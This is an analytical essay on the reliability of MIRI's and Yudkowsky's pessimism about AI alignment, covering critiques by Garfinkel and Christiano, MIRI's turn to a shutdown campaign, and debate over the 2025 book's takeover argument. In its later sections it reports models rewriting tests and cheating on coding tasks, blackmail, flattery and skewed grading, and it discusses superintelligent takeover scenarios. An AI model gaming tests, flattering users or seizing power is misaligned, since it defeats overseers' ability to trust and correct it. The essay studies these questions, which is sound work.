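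Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but denied that such people give unusually reliable probabilities. The first person to take the lab-leak theory of Covid seriously, for example, isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Garfinkel later added that people can be early to an idea because they are overconfident, and that they may then become attached to it. He gave some credit to people like Karnofsky, who was at first dismissive of the danger, for at least showing that they can change their minds.

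Garfinkel's distinction seems right. Ngo's point about effective altruism is good evidence for the broad claim that AI is dangerous if people came to accept that claim because they found the arguments convincing. If they accepted it partly because they admired Yudkowsky, their agreement is weaker evidence. But almost everyone in the dispute already accepted the broad claim and wanted to know whether the chance of extinction was nearer 5% or 99%.

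### Correcting for overconfidence

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident. He proposed that people correct for this but still give substantial weight to the direction of Yudkowsky's views. He thought few people had a coherent picture of the whole subject, and that it was a mistake to dismiss one because its probabilities were too high.

Ngo illustrated this with the question of how much an organisation to treat Yudkowsky's health problems would be worth. He assumed that its value depended on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research were right. Suppose that Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. If you defer entirely to one side or the other, your answers differ ninefold. But suppose you halve Yudkowsky's confidence, give the result 30% of the weight and give everyone else the remaining 70%:

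0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

An estimate of 20% is only twice the 10% you would reach by ignoring Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a decision in a field with so many other uncertainties.

Shah, who took part in the same discussion, answered that the differences were often far larger. He imagined a funder deciding whether to pay for work to prevent extinction by an engineered disease. That work does no good if AI kills everyone anyway, so a funder who gives AI doom a 50% chance should halve its value, while one who gives it 99.99% should divide the value by 10,000. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and he took it less seriously after a MIRI employee doubted it. His general point doesn't depend on that figure, because at 99% the funder should still divide by 100.

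By the end, Ngo and Shah partly agreed. Ngo preferred to treat each expert as proposing a set of policies, and to divide money and effort among those policies according to how much weight each expert deserved. Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer, but noted that you still have to choose the weights. Cutting one expert's weight from 50% to 30% redirects a fifth of all your money and effort. Garfinkel's evidence about Yudkowsky's record is relevant to that choice, whichever method of deference you prefer.

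Many researchers outside MIRI already think that alignment research might well fail to succeed in time. MIRI's distinctive claim is that success in time is *very* unlikely. Ngo's proposal to keep the direction of Yudkowsky's view but correct his confidence would therefore remove most of the difference between MIRI's verdict and theirs.

### What Garfinkel took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that it would be fair to call his central claim "importantly under-supported". He had given some reasons to distrust Yudkowsky's forecasts but had not really weighed them against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight. He said he should either have defended the claim properly or presented the essay as just some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

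He also wished he had explained where the examples came from. Some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and had formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He picked the first examples that came to mind, then realised that he couldn't defend them as representative. On takeoff, he now wanted to say only that high confidence had been unreasonable in the early and middle 2000s, since the published arguments still had large gaps. Shah and another commenter had suggested a more charitable reading of the coherence arguments, and he thought he might drop that example.

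Garfinkel still believed that Yudkowsky was substantially biased towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that many people were deferring to him whether or not they meant to. He pointed to the reaction to "Death with Dignity", which he thought would have had far less effect under another author's name.

The original essay's argument holds up in a narrower form that is still useful. The two clear failures are more than fifteen years old, so they are weak evidence of how Yudkowsky reasons now. They do show that he could be very confident about the future of technology on poor evidence. A reader who relies on his word alone should trust his exact probabilities less than his ability to notice problems.

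### What Christiano accepted and rejected

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano went through Yudkowsky's arguments themselves and listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He rejected MIRI's view of takeoff and thought researchers could learn a great deal from experiments, but still accepted a surprising amount of MIRI's pessimism.

He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years, and possibly months, of AI first having a large impact. He thought that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the most important problems, and that no existing plan had an especially high chance of working without major revision. He also agreed that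 companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure wouldn't force them to solve it.

None of this requires a theory of ideal reasoning or an AI that rapidly improves itself. The claim that the field was neglecting the hard parts of the problem therefore can't be merely a product of MIRI's early assumptions. Christiano even accepted Yudkowsky's advice to maximise the log odds of success when things look bleak.

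Christiano mainly disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much researchers can learn before the first critical attempt at alignment. He agreed that developers have to get that attempt right, but accused Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring that they can't learn anything useful beforehand. Christiano argued that researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures, including deception, which they can study early. Yudkowsky had worried that deception would hide other problems. Christiano replied that this hardly changes the odds, because if researchers can't solve deception, everyone dies anyway, and if they can, they will be able to see the remaining problems and work on them.

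Christiano also argued that before any system can invent nanotechnology, weaker systems will be able to suggest research ideas and find faults in them, which will speed up work on both alignment and more powerful AI. He thought the weaker systems couldn't easily hide their abilities, because training keeps selecting for AI that does impressive things. *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a later LessWrong essay, traced much of their dispute over takeoff to whether developers can stop at an AI that does research by itself but isn't yet far more competent than people. If they can't, they may get very little help with alignment from AI before the dangerous system arrives.

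Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers choose what they select for. He thought humans carefully bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have turned out that way, at least up to present human levels of ability. This is more reassuring than the example of birth control, but he also thought it plausible that the breeding would stop working somewhere far above the human level.

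He dismissed the idea that MIRI's own failures showed how hard alignment is. Society had put very little effort into the problem, and he thought MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established sciences routinely solve. He concluded that nobody really knew how difficult alignment was, and that it might well be very hard.

Christiano also argued that if twenty years of experience had given Yudkowsky good evidence for his intuitions, he should be able to predict events better than people who didn't share them. Christiano offered to make competing forecasts on any questions Yudkowsky chose. He thought Yudkowsky had a habit of naming something that would matter in the long run and simply asserting that it would matter soon, but always at some point still in the future. He therefore considered Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess and thought Yudkowsky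 overestimated it.

This is a more serious criticism than Garfinkel's list of old mistakes. Yudkowsky could reply that if the dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems, there may be no early forecasts on which the two views differ. He might be right, but then he can't also claim that past events strongly confirm his way of thinking.

### Agreement in a small field

Garfinkel preferred that laypeople take the average estimate of everyone who has studied AI risk for a reasonable time, rather than defer to Yudkowsky. He warned in a footnote that selection effects might make this average too high.

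Deference inside the group makes this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one famous pessimist puts the chance of extinction at 99% and nine other people, judging independently, would each put it at 10%. Their average is about 19%. If each of the nine moves halfway towards the pessimist's estimate, the average rises to about 59%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Selection into the field may explain why alignment researchers are more worried than outsiders, but it can't explain why Yudkowsky is so much more worried than other alignment researchers. They also chose to work on this danger, yet a MIRI employee who agreed with much of Yudkowsky's thinking wrote in 2022 that most of them gave far lower estimates than he did. The difference must come from something more specific to him, such as his reasoning, experience or temperament.

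Social pressure also affects which opinions become public. A commenter on Christiano's list said they had privately written a largely matching one when "AGI Ruin" appeared. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would do this privately, and urged people who disagreed with him to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. Another participant told him that most readers took his posts to mean that, unless they were someone like Christiano, they should assume they couldn't think properly about alignment and keep quiet.

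Yudkowsky suspected that pessimists had kept quiet too. He thought this was why the field's mood had darkened so quickly after he was the first to say openly that everyone was going to die.

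## 2023 to 2024: MIRI turns from research to public communication

MIRI's staff had long kept quiet in public because they worried that talk about how powerful AI could become would only excite people and make them build it faster. Gretta Duleba, whom MIRI hired in 2023 to manage its communications, explained this in the comments on MIRI's announcement of its new leadership. By then many of her colleagues thought it was too late for silence to help. They were used to people in the technology industry brushing off arguments about extinction, but found the general public much more receptive. "I think it's time to freak them out," Duleba wrote.

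Another MIRI employee recalled in the same thread that MIRI had joined the calls to stop building AGI by late December 2022, mostly on principle and for lack of better ideas. It became optimistic about policy only later, in 2023. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless that February, and in March he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported that the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing.

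Bourgon replaced Soares as chief executive in 2023, on trial from February and officially from June. Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. Bourgon wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky showed their despair openly, and that this was hard on the organisation because they were its chief executive and its founder. He hoped to do better at rallying people.

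### The January 2024 strategy

Bourgon's update listed three objectives for MIRI. First, it would try to increase the chance that major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Second, it would explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the first objective. Third, it would continue some research, part of which would now serve the other two objectives. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

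Until recently, Bourgon wrote, MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. It had since become somewhat less hopeful about a technical solution and somewhat more hopeful about an agreement. The public, he wrote, had responded sensibly to Yudkowsky's interview and article. The machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken out about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon himself had attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

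Bourgon reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. They now thought it more plausible that someone could build an AI capable of destroying the world with few or no further advances in algorithms, which is a reason to think less time remains. In the staff poll that autumn, a majority expected AGI in under ten years, with a median of nine. But Bourgon reported no similar change in how much work remained, and he quoted Yudkowsky from late 2021 to show how dire things looked. MIRI had therefore become more pessimistic about the pace of alignment work mainly because the deadline seemed closer.

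MIRI did not expect its new plan to work either. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Seth Herd, an outsider who had found MIRI's strategy baffling, wrote in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that campaigning for a shutdown while expecting to fail looked absurd at first. After studying MIRI's arguments, he concluded that the campaign was the least hopeless option given MIRI's view of the world.

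### Which came first

In November 2021, more than a year before its public campaign, MIRI published a discussion in which Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim." He still doubted then that frightening the public would achieve much, so a wish to run a campaign can't explain where the pessimism came from.

The 2021 message would also have made a poor campaign, since people rarely give time or money to a cause that its own leaders consider lost. A campaign has to convince people that the danger is great and that they can do something about it, and MIRI came to believe the second only in 2023. In January 2024 Bourgon said the situation looked a little less bleak than a year earlier.

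MIRI had lost most of its hope in research before it turned to public communication. It gave up on its main research programme in 2020 and spent the next two years looking for another plan. This timing weakens the reasonable suspicion that MIRI's pessimism about research was a convenient justification for the change.

### The agent-foundations team leaves

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent-foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about its work producing significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it run itself as a separate group that used MIRI's legal status and raised its own money, but decided against both.

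Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly the same research, and he planned to. His main question was still when one intelligence can trust another, including a smarter version of itself.

Some readers thought the decision contradicted MIRI's own plan. They asked why MIRI wouldn't keep paying people to work on the problems that a pause is meant to give researchers time to solve. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to support it themselves. The employee still thought the world was better off with the team's work than without it. Another commenter had drafted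 an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. This commenter thought the researchers would be better off with a home of their own than in an organisation that had no hope for their work. In December a member of MIRI's communications staff told the forum user Roko that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before".

MIRI had said that most alignment research would come too late, and it was at least consistent in applying this judgement to the research it had spent a decade defending. This suggests that it was not merely protecting its reputation, since keeping a small, respected team of mathematicians would have been an easier way to do that.

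If Demski is right, some of MIRI's slow progress came from its own secrecy, and that part isn't evidence of how hard alignment is. He thought secrecy slowed research down a good deal because nobody outside could respond to it. Soares had argued in 2018 that explaining MIRI's ideas to outsiders would slow the research down. Demski had also come to feel burned out by secret work, partly because he couldn't see how it would ever affect the world.

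### Why a campaign makes a verdict costlier to retract

Duleba set out MIRI's communications strategy in May 2024 under the heading "Shut it Down". MIRI wanted to persuade the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers, followed by their advisers and then the public, whose votes policymakers need. It planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a longer online reference.

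Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, and she gave three reasons why MIRI wouldn't be. She said plenty of other organisations were already making cautious, pragmatic arguments, though many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also said audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Finally, she believed that only the full, blunt message could persuade governments to take such drastic action, because ordinary political bargaining would reduce it to useless compromises.

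A research group that changes its mind about alignment can write a paper explaining why and start a new project. By the end of 2024, MIRI would also have had to tell the officials it had lobbied that its central premise was wrong, disappoint its allies and supporters, drop a book already under way, and find other work for its new staff. Even honest people tend to wait for stronger evidence when changing their minds in public would be this disruptive.

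A little algebra shows the effect. Let q be the probability, by MIRI's own lights, that its verdict is wrong. Let K be what it costs MIRI to keep a wrong verdict and R what it costs to withdraw a right one. MIRI does better to withdraw only if the expected cost of keeping the verdict is higher:

qK > (1 − q)R, which means q > R / (R + K)

If the two losses are equal, MIRI should withdraw the verdict once it seems more likely wrong than right. If a campaign makes the loss from withdrawing (R) four times the loss from persisting, the probability that the verdict is wrong (q) has to exceed 80%. An outsider would then hear the same statement whether MIRI privately thought the chance of error was 10% or 75%. These figures are invented, but any increase in R raises the threshold, so outsiders can infer less from MIRI's not having retracted than they could in 2021.

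Part of R would be high even for a completely disinterested organisation, because if MIRI is right, withdrawing its warning could help get everyone killed. That is a good reason to keep campaigning on an uncertain belief, but not to keep describing the belief as nearly certain.

MIRI could in principle soften its verdict and keep its campaign. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, explained why in the comments on the January update. He gave a 50% chance that alignment fails and the future loses most of its value, and a 50% chance that this happens even if alignment succeeds, for example because people misuse the technology. Together these imply

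0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

or a 75% chance of a terrible outcome. He considered figures like his more than enough to justify a pause, though half of his probability is on alignment succeeding. But a MIRI employee replied that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". For at least some of MIRI's staff, then, giving up the verdict would mean giving up much of the case for the campaign.

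There are also pressures in the other direction. Duleba wanted MIRI to have a reputation for straight talk, which it would lose if people found out it had hidden a change of mind. She conceded that MIRI was new to communications and policy and was very likely making some mistakes. She had already admitted one in the 2023 thread. In the *TIME* article, which she had helped to edit, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and she said MIRI hadn't foreseen how people would take it. Bourgon wrote that if an old MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, MIRI should just ditch it. MIRI has ditched strategies before, but it had not urged governments to act on any of them.

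### Who joins, and who argues back

For her first few hires, Duleba wanted people who had excellent communication skills, used only valid arguments, and were "aligned with MIRI's perspective". She hoped that a bigger team could later hire good writers and teach them the perspective. Campaigns normally hire this way. An anti-smoking charity, for example, looks for press officers who already oppose smoking.

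Staff turnover in 2024 strengthened the selection effect that already made agreement among MIRI's staff weak evidence. A reader of MIRI's update on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that MIRI had recruited many of its staff partly for their optimism about solving alignment. In 2024 MIRI was adding people who shared its pessimism, while a team that still wanted to work on alignment left. If a later survey of MIRI's staff showed more agreement than the 2021 survey, this turnover could explain it without any new evidence about AI.

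MIRI published a dissent by its research manager, Lisa Thiergart, in a footnote to the January update. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought its real advantage in the longer term was research, and that it should hire *more* people to do experiments. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards based on things they could measure. She thought solid technical arguments for government scientists and decision-makers in the labs were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. She didn't expect substantial regulation within one to three years.

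Thiergart's note shows that MIRI was willing to publish dissent from a senior employee, and she went on to help start its new technical governance team, which studies how AI regulation could work in practice. But she dissented from MIRI's strategy and didn't say that alignment research was likely to succeed in time, so her note isn't evidence of disagreement with MIRI's pessimism about that research.

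Duleba knew that a campaign could become insulated from criticism, so she wanted MIRI to keep talking to very technical audiences as a way of "putting ourselves on trial". She thought only they could hold it to a high standard. Some of those people didn't think MIRI was doing this. A commenter on the June newsletter guessed that Matthew Barnett, a persistent critic, had put about a hundred times as much effort into answering MIRI as MIRI had into answering him, at least in public. Another commenter replied that MIRI had published more dialogues with its critics than almost any other organisation in the field, and should now concentrate on "curious and important newcomers" such as policymakers.

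That may be the right priority for a campaign, and newcomers ask questions that insiders have forgotten. Reporters, for example, often ask MIRI why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. But newcomers are poorly placed to notice if MIRI has misjudged the state of alignment research, so the more time MIRI spends with them, the less often anyone will test its judgment.

### Slow progress and impossibility

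The commenter who accused MIRI of over-anchoring on its own concepts also argued that conceptual progress can happen quickly, and that outsiders often can't see it until it is finished. The commenter's examples were Newton and Einstein, who each made several major discoveries within about a year. The commenter thought somebody might solve alignment, or at least clear up most of the confusion, within ten years, and worried that a general turn to policy would leave fewer people trying original approaches.

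Ten years is close to the median in MIRI's poll, so this commenter and MIRI could roughly agree about the deadline and still reach different conclusions. The examples from physics make the commenter's argument look a little stronger than it is, because we remember the problems that somebody solved. The commenter noted that Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step, so a field can come that close and still need someone else to finish the work. But the argument shows that a decade without visible progress is weaker evidence of hopelessness than it seems to people in the field.

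MIRI accepted part of this. Bourgon wrote that a breakthrough, if it came, would probably come from an unexpected direction. Soares and Yudkowsky were much more pessimistic. They thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make themselves smarter, for instance by running human minds on computers. This implies that even a long pause wouldn't be enough for researchers like today's, so it is a claim about human ability more than about pace. MIRI's own failed research is very weak evidence for it. Bourgon noted that others at MIRI had different levels of hope.

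Others feared that MIRI's pessimism would be self-fulfilling. One commenter thought MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem, and another predicted that it would fail to influence politics but succeed in putting people off technical research. Someone replied that discouraging people from hopeless research does them a service. That is true only if MIRI is right that the research is hopeless. If it is wrong, the loss of those researchers will make its pessimism look more justified than it was.

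### If alignment seems to go well

Wei Dai mainly worried that MIRI would lose credibility. If MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely hard, and AI companies then seemed to make good progress within a few years, people would stop listening to MIRI, and perhaps to everyone else who had called for a pause. This would happen even if the progress was an illusion, because most people couldn't tell it from real progress. Dai said he had argued since 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about how quickly it could solve alignment itself. To him, it now seemed overconfident about how hard alignment was.

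The commenter orthonormal replied that MIRI should say what it believes. If MIRI turns out to be wrong about alignment, orthonormal argued, people should trust it less on other subjects and put more trust in whichever organisations got it right. A MIRI employee said they had drafted a nearly identical reply. The employee added that Soares was less categorical than Yudkowsky about the difficulty of alignment and might be less surprised by a breakthrough, and that some of their colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares.

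This is the right attitude for a source that wants people to trust it, and it means accepting in advance a penalty for being wrong. But it is hard to decide when that penalty is due. MIRI doesn't expect success on weak systems to carry over to strong ones, so it can accept every encouraging result and remain pessimistic. Unless it says beforehand what genuine progress would look like, nobody can tell whether it has been wrong.

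Another reader made much the same complaint as Christiano had in 2022, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's communications strategy. The reader put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and took several people at MIRI to put it above 80% without a global pause. The reader argued that a theory that supports such confidence should make some surprising prediction about what happens before extinction, and that MIRI had rarely offered one. Yudkowsky usually answered that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them.

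One commenter defended him by pointing out that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 although they can't forecast the weather two months ahead. Another replied that climate scientists also forecast the climate in 2040 and 2070, and that we would distrust their forecast for 2100 if they didn't. A third offered a better defence, which was that Leonardo da Vinci could see that human flight was possible, because birds fly, without knowing anything about how people would achieve it.

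Leonardo's reasoning supports the claim that superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't help much with claims about the path, such as how fast alignment research is moving. Anyone who says that the research is moving too slowly to finish in about ten years should be able to name something that researchers still won't have managed after three or five. Duleba explained that MIRI wasn't building demonstrations of frightening AI partly because the abilities that worried it most couldn't be demonstrated until it was too late. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why MIRI couldn't set milestones for alignment research.

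### "Paid to be doomers"

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked the motives of people who warn about AI, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published. He divided them into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the Baptists who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol in the United States and the bootleggers who made money from Prohibition. SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site, quotes him describing the Baptists as naive ideologues and the Bootleggers as cynical operators who usually win because they end up with regulations that protect them from competition. According to Disconnect, a technology blog, he also wrote that some of the people spreading fear were "paid to be doomers".

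MIRI is not a Bootlegger in his sense, because it sells no AI and the halt it wants would not protect any product of its own from competitors. But it does pay people to warn about AI, and since 2023 that has been its main work. If the charge is only that MIRI pays people to do this, it is true but proves little, since hospitals also pay doctors to warn people about cancer. The payments would discredit MIRI's pessimism only if they were the reason MIRI is pessimistic.

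That is unlikely, because MIRI reached its verdict before the campaign and planned the campaign without knowing who would pay for it. In December 2024 MIRI told supporters that it hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019 and didn't know how many past funders of its alignment research would also support communications and policy. It thought the new work might be harder to fund, which would force it to scale back drastically. It could take this risk because it had received large gifts in earlier years.

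But MIRI also wrote that the new work might well be *easier* to fund, since extinction from AI had become a popular subject and the case for a halt was simpler and less technical than the case for its mathematics. So MIRI could see the incentive, and it had a strong interest in what donors wanted to support even though it didn't know whether they would give. As the earlier gifts run out, MIRI will increasingly depend on donors who find its warning convincing. That dependence didn't create the warning, but it could make the warning harder to withdraw.

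Andreessen said he wouldn't normally question the motives of sincere people. He made an exception because he thought their position offered no testable hypothesis and couldn't be falsified, and because some of them were calling for violence, presumably a reference to Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes. Yudkowsky's own 2008 rule allows people to question motives when clear evidence is missing, but it applies to Andreessen too. As Disconnect pointed out, his firm invests in AI companies, and his enthusiasm could raise their value.

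## 2025: Whether the book's argument still depends on MIRI's older assumptions

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's short book for general readers, came out on 16 September 2025. In the first part they explain why they think superintelligence would kill everyone, in the second they tell a story in which an AI called Sable takes over, and in the third they ask governments to halt the research. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that the two had reached "new heights of unambivalence".

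The title omits a condition. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the full thesis is about anyone who builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, set out the argument in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), using a list of points from a review by Peter Wildeford. Most of it comes down to four premises:

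1. Developers grow AI systems through training. They don't craft them piece by piece, and they don't understand how the results work.
2. Training an AI to behave well doesn't fix what it will want once it is much more capable.
3. A superintelligence that wanted something else would get rid of humanity, and humanity couldn't stop it.
4. Nobody would survive a failure, so people get no second attempt.

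The list doesn't include a fast takeoff or agent foundations' picture of an AI as pursuing its goals consistently and efficiently. But a reader may still need one or both to get from the premises to the conclusion.

Clara Collier, who edits *Asterisk* magazine and worries about superintelligence, thought the book's argument still depended on a fast takeoff. Her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), called it "a key plank of previous iterations of the MIRI story" and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had given it two sentences. An earlier version of the review made the same complaint about an intelligence explosion. Harms objected, and Yudkowsky said his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff. In the comments on Harms's essay, Collier conceded that her wording had been too extreme, but she stood by a narrower claim, that the argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first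 AGI and earlier systems.

A discontinuity is a jump so large that the systems before it are a poor guide to the ones after it. Progress could be slow on average and still come in such jumps, for example if developers trained one enormous model every ten years. It can also be very fast without any jumps. Harms's example of this was AI 2027, a scenario whose forecasters extrapolated existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

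### Grown, not crafted

Training sets the billions of values inside a neural network, called weights, and nobody decides what each one is for. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares predicting a model's behaviour from its weights to predicting a person's behaviour from their DNA. AI engineers understand even less about how weights produce behaviour than is understood about how DNA does. This problem exists however fast AI improves, and would exist even for an AI with no goals, so it depends on neither of MIRI's older assumptions.

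Collier objected that how an AI is built made no difference to MIRI's conclusion. In 2006 Yudkowsky already expected AIs to end up with alien values, although he then assumed that programmers would craft them. On her account, he thought an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself, so it would hardly matter how anyone built the first version. Harms didn't remember this ever being the argument. As he recalled, the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or specify a process that would arrive at them.

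Yudkowsky's posts from 2008 give both Collier and Harms some support. He wanted an AI's values to stay fixed through a billion changes to its code, which is close to Collier's version. But the AI he imagined filling the galaxy with smiley faces went wrong because of what its makers had taught it, so Harms is right that self-improvement was never the whole problem.

His reply doesn't remove the suspicion that MIRI would have reached the same conclusion about any kind of AI. Not understanding an AI's inner workings is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know what it wants, even if the claim is that it wants something terrible.

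### What training produces

An observer who knew only that natural selection favours creatures with many descendants would have had trouble predicting that humans would love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI developers to have the same trouble predicting what their AIs will want. An AI might acquire complicated preferences that make it helpful in training but lead it to do something very different once it has more power.

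This doesn't require a fast takeoff, but it does require an AI that wants things. The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* thought Yudkowsky and Soares never established that a capable AI must come to want anything. When reposting the review, the reviewer added that a recent Anthropic experiment suggested AIs might be starting to want things. Models grading transcripts gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. The models were apparently steering towards an outcome, though wanting to spare someone a punishment isn't very alien.

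An AI can want things in this modest sense without resembling the ideal reasoner of agent foundations. Collier pointed out that every major lab is openly trying to build AI that forms goals and carries out long-term plans. If the labs succeed, their AI will steer towards goals, whether or not its preferences are perfectly consistent.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who also reviewed the book that September, criticized the comparison with evolution. He thought it gave laypeople the gist of how training works but was a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He argued that no one was guiding evolution to produce creatures that would want descendants in unfamiliar situations, whereas developers try to make AI behave well in such situations and can test it in many of them first.

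Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a more technical objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They pointed out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains far less information than the brain and nothing that a creature learns during its life. Selection therefore has only a crude influence on what the creature ends up wanting, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They thought gradient descent was more like the way a child learns. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, and their essay set off a quarrel about whether they or MIRI had the stronger financial reason for bias.

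This is a strong objection to using evolution as an estimate of the odds. But a developer who can adjust every weight may still not control what the AI does in situations that nobody trained it for, or even what it learns from its training. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Anthropic could adjust every weight in the model, and it presumably didn't want the model to cheat.

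They listed this among six kinds of evidence that AIs "steer in alien directions". The others included models that resorted to blackmail, a model that praised Hitler, and chatbots that flattered users or encouraged their delusions. Barnett and colleagues answered that all of these behaviours were distinctly human. They added that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to favour making humans more intelligent, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept morally similar superintelligent AIs.

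Collier had made a similar point about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and seemed to become jealous when it failed. Harms doubted that anyone knew Sydney's motives, or that attributing human motives to it made sense. He is right that human-sounding words don't prove human motives, but that leaves open whether Sydney's motives were alien.

The cases do show that training often fails to produce the behaviour developers want, and Harms can fairly reject Collier's suggestion that developers have already solved this for existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares went much further when they wrote that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however anyone trains it. An AI with human motives could still be very dangerous, but as a commenter on the Mechanize essay pointed out, that is a different argument from theirs and needs to be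 judged separately.

### Whether a superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares first have to show that a superintelligence with strange preferences would have a reason to remove people. They argue that a world full of flourishing humans is not "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes". That is very likely true, but the conclusion that the AI would get rid of us follows only if the AI looks for the most efficient way to fulfil its purposes and is willing to do whatever that takes.

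The book's argument still needs something close to the agent-foundations picture here. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who largely defended the book, made the assumption explicit in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), when he restated its premise as the claim that a superintelligence would "effectively maximize some goal". As Rohin Shah had pointed out, the theorems about consistent preferences don't show that an AI will want anything ambitious. An AI could have strange preferences and still be cautious, or satisfied with a modest share of what it wants.

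Mowshowitz read MacAskill as thinking that AIs might dislike risk enough to settle for a salary rather than try to take over. Mowshowitz found this confused and replied that even slightly imperfect alignment is catastrophic in a superhuman AI. That is true of an AI that maximises its goal, but MacAskill was questioning whether an AI would do that.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer five suggested reasons an AI might spare us, including that we could be useful to it, trade with it or make good pets. Collier thought some of their answers were good, but noted that people had made all the same arguments by 2008.

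MIRI's defenders have a newer argument that doesn't depend on theorems. A commenter on Harms's essay noted that recent models had rewritten tests to get around coding problems they couldn't solve. Companies reward AI for finishing difficult tasks, so they may produce systems that push past obstacles, and a much more capable one might treat human control as an obstacle too. This gives developers a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that every superintelligence would pursue its goals so relentlessly.

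Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that the AI would succeed. They note that chess and Go programs didn't stop improving when they reached human level. Collier answered that the ability to take over the world depends on the world as well as the AI. She thought AIs might surpass human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to take over alone. For example, biologists had told her that the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would require many slow real-world experiments. Barnett and colleagues compared an AI at this stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily wipe out humanity.

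Harms answered that "it" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. An AI like that would win by definition, but we can't infer from the definition when anyone would build one or how well everyone else could defend themselves by then. A fast takeoff would help MIRI's argument because people would have hardly any time to prepare, whereas in a slow takeoff the defenders would have powerful AIs too.

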